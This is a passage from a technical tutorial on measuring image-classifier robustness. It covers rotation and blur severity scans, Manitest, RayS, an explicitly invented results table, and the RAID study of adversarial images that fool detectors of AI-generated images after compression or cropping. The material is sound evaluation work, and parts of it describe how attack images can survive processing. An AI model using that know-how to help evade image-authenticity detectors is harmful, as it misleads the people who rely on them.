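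Binary search can miss the nearest error here, as it can on a line between two pictures, because the label may change more than once. Suppose a classifier mislabels a cat at rotations from 6° to 9°, gets it right again up to 22°, and is wrong from there to the limit of 30°. The search first tests 15°, where the label is right, and ends at 22°, missing the errors between 6° and 9°. If the label were also right at 30°, the search would have no wrong label to start from, and a tester who checked only the highest severity would pass the picture.

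The remedy is an outward scan followed by a binary search within one step, which OPT also uses for its first direction. With steps of 2°, the scan finds the error at 6°, and five more queries narrow the answer to about a sixteenth of a degree. The scan can still miss an error that exists only between 6.5° and 7.5°, so the result is an upper limit on the true minimum severity. This matters for rotation because Engstrom and colleagues often found several separate ranges of damaging angles. Blur steadily removes detail, so it may leave fewer gaps between damaging ranges. A tester can check this with a full scan of a few dozen pictures.

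Some pictures don't fail within the limit. Suppose the smallest rotations that make five pictures fail are 6°, 12°, 25° and, for the last two, more than 30°. The median is 25°. If the tester drops the last two, the median becomes 12° and the classifier looks much more fragile than it is. Calculating an average would require guessing values for those two, so the median is the safer summary as long as more than half the pictures fail.

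The tester can also turn the minimum severities into a curve like those for attacks by counting, for every severity s, the pictures with s* ≤ s. This curve never falls as s increases, but the error rate at exactly s can, because a picture may fail at one severity and pass at a higher one, as the cat above does at 8° and 15°. The matching curve for an attack counts the pictures with an adversarial example at distance ε or less. An attack that keeps reducing the distance gives the whole curve in one run. The fast gradient sign method at one ε gives a single point, and it can miss an error partway along its step, just as a test at 30° can miss one at 8°. Scanning along the signed direction from zero to ε finds many of these errors with a few extra queries.

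A combination of transformations has several severities, so "smallest" needs a definition. For example, it isn't obvious whether a 10° rotation is larger than a 3-pixel shift. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how much the picture changes as it is gradually transformed. It treats all the rotated and shifted versions of a picture as points on a curved surface in the space of possible pictures, and defines the size of a transformation as the length of the shortest path along that surface from the original to the transformed version.

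Suppose that each degree of rotation moves a picture by an ℓ2 distance of 0.8 and each pixel of shift moves it by 2. If the two movements are at right angles and their rates stay constant, a rotation of 3° with a shift of 1 pixel has a length of √(2.4² + 2²), or about 3.1, compared with 2.4 for the rotation alone. In real pictures the rates vary from place to place and are higher for fine patterns than for smooth areas. The direct ℓ2 distance between the original and the final picture would be a poorer measure, because it soon stops growing. For example, a striped shirt shifted by one full stripe is almost unchanged by this measure.

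Manitest computes the lengths with the Fast Marching algorithm, which checks transformations in order of distance from the original image and stops at the first one that changes the label. This order avoids the problem with binary search, although the method can still miss errors that lie between the points of its grid. It applies to any classifier, and Fawzi and Frossard used it to show that convolutional networks become more invariant with depth and that training on transformed pictures greatly affects invariance.

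Testers can also borrow a shortcut from RayS, which checks a new direction with one query before measuring it. Suppose the classifier mislabels a photograph rotated by 12°, which is 40% of the 30° limit. To find out whether blur is relatively more damaging, the tester blurs the original photograph at 40% of the blur limit. If the label is still right, blur is probably no worse than rotation for this photograph, and the tester can skip the full blur scan. As with RayS, the shortcut misses errors that appear at a lower severity and then disappear.

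### An invented report

The following results are invented. A classifier classifies 900 photographs correctly, and a tester tries four methods on all of them. The pixel attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the transformations combine rotations of up to 30° with small shifts.

| Method | What it uses per picture | Pictures fooled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | One gradient | 180 | 20% |
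| RayS | Up to 10,000 labels | 720 | 80% |
| One random transformation | One label | 63 | 7% |
| Worst-of-10 | Ten labels | 225 | 25% |

The gap between the first two rows is the most informative. The fast gradient sign method uses the classifier's gradients and RayS doesn't, yet RayS fools the classifier on four times as many pictures with the same ε. One possible reason is gradient masking, where gradients mislead an attacker even though misclassified images lie close by. Another is that a single step is too weak even with accurate gradients, because the loss is curved and the best direction changes along the way. RayS can also use thousands of queries to refine its search direction.

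Running an iterated attack, such as PGD with 50 steps from several random starts, helps to tell these apart. If PGD fools about 700 pictures, the gradients are useful over most of the allowed range and the single step was too crude. If it fools only 220, something is preventing the gradients from leading to errors that RayS found. Masking is then the most likely cause, but the tester should first rule out a badly chosen step size and a programming error. The loss could also be the cause, since changing it made a large difference on one of the defended networks in Chen and Gu's tests of RayS.

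PGD may succeed in its later steps even though the gradient at the original picture is misleading, as with Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. Their one-step attack with a random start tests for this and takes little extra computation. If it fools far more pictures than the plain step, the gradient at the original picture is misleading. If smaller plain steps work better than the full one, the full step is overshooting.

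If every picture had the same 7% chance of failing on each transformation, the worst-of-10 test would have fooled about 52% of them. It fooled fewer, so a minority of pictures must account for most of the failures. The tester can check whether those pictures have something in common, such as small objects near the edge. More tries would probably find more of them, and a scan of several hundred settings would still use far fewer queries than RayS was allowed.

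The table's rates of 80% for pixel changes and 25% for rotations can't be used to rank the two dangers, because the rates depend on limits that have no common unit. There is no basis for equating a change of eight brightness levels with a rotation of 30°. A pixel budget of 2/255 might lower the pixel rate to 15%, which is below the rate for rotations, so the tester could reverse the order by choosing the limits. The rotation rate might also fall, to 12%, with a limit of 10°. The methods also differ greatly in how much searching they involve.

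Comparing two classifiers within one row is more meaningful, because the limits and the effort are then the same. The two rows may still rank the classifiers differently, because training against pixel changes doesn't reliably protect against rotations. If a second classifier scored 40% under RayS and 60% under worst-of-10, it would be more robust to pixel changes and less robust to rotations. The better choice would depend on where the classifier will be used. A classifier on a moving robot will certainly receive tilted pictures, but it may never be attacked. Both rates are also valid only if the changed pictures still match their labels.

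The tester can usefully combine the rows by counting the pictures that fail under at least one method. In the example, this number lies between 720 and 900. If both pixel attacks fail on 45 of the pictures that fail under worst-of-10, the rotations have revealed errors that the pixel attacks missed. Those 45 pictures are more interesting than the other 180, for which RayS or the fast gradient sign method had already found an error.

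### Attack images after flips and compression

An image can also be both attacked and transformed, as when an attacker uploads an adversarial image to a website that compresses or crops it before it reaches a classifier. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) studied such changes on detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. For each of seven detectors, they made adversarial images with ten steps of PGD on the other six. They then flipped, compressed or resized these images and tested the remaining detector on them.

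They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random AI-generated picture a higher score than a random real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, one that guesses at random has 0.5, and one that ranks every pair the wrong way round has 0. Their "attack success rate" is the percentage by which AUROC falls from its value on untouched pictures, whereas the term usually means the share of pictures that fool the detector. A fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.45, for example, is a success rate of 50%.

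The next table lists the smallest and largest drops at ε = 16/255. Three of the detectors build on CLIP, and the other four are convolutional networks.

| Change to the finished attack image | CLIP-based detectors | Convolutional detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5–97.6% | 54.7–87.0% |
| Random horizontal flip | 78.6–94.1% | 54.2–86.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 45.2–67.2% | 55.6–83.2% |
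| Random crop of 64 by 64 pixels | 22.7–42.6% | 7.7–43.7% |
| Shrinking to 64 by 64 pixels | 4.4–52.5% | 3.2–60.9% |

Flipping hardly weakened the attack, but each picture had only a 50% chance of being flipped, so flipping all of them might have a larger effect. JPEG compression affected the results little for the convolutional detectors but a lot for those based on CLIP. Larger changes to the pixels survived compression better. At ε = 32/255, the falls after JPEG compression ranged from 59.0% to 93.1% across the seven detectors.

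The low figures for cropping don't mean that the detectors recovered. One detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on untouched pictures. The attack lowered this to 0.13, so the detector ranked most pairs the wrong way round. When the attacked pictures were cropped, the AUROC was about 0.56, which is 43.7% below its original value and only slightly better than guessing. Cropping removed most of the picture along with most of the attack's pattern.

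Eddoubi and colleagues compared every result with the AUROC on pictures that were neither attacked nor processed. Some of the remaining drop in AUROC may therefore come from the compression or cropping itself. A complete test runs the classifier on the original picture, the transformed picture, the attacked picture, and the attacked picture after the transformation. If compression alone lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 85%, the tester shouldn't expect more than 85% on compressed attack images, even if compression removes the attack completely.

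As a control for the attack, they added random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit to a subset of 1,000 pictures and compared its effect with that of PGD. Across the three budgets tested, noise lowered AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while PGD lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%, so a detector that passed the noise test could still fail badly under attack. Because noise is a common setting in robustness tests, this comparison comes close to running a transformation test and a gradient attack side by side.

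These attack images may be more robust than those from a label-only attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and can use its whole budget to do so. HopSkipJumpAttack and similar methods search for the smallest change that works, and stop just past the decision boundary. Compression, a slight blur or even rounding to whole brightness levels could return such an image to its correct label. Saving the RAID images as PNG files, which also rounds their values, changed AUROC by at most 0.01, but that result may not hold for an image that barely crosses the boundary. A tester should save each finished image, reload it and query it again before counting it as a success. To check whether it would survive compression too, the tester can move it a little further past the boundary, within the same ε, and test both versions.
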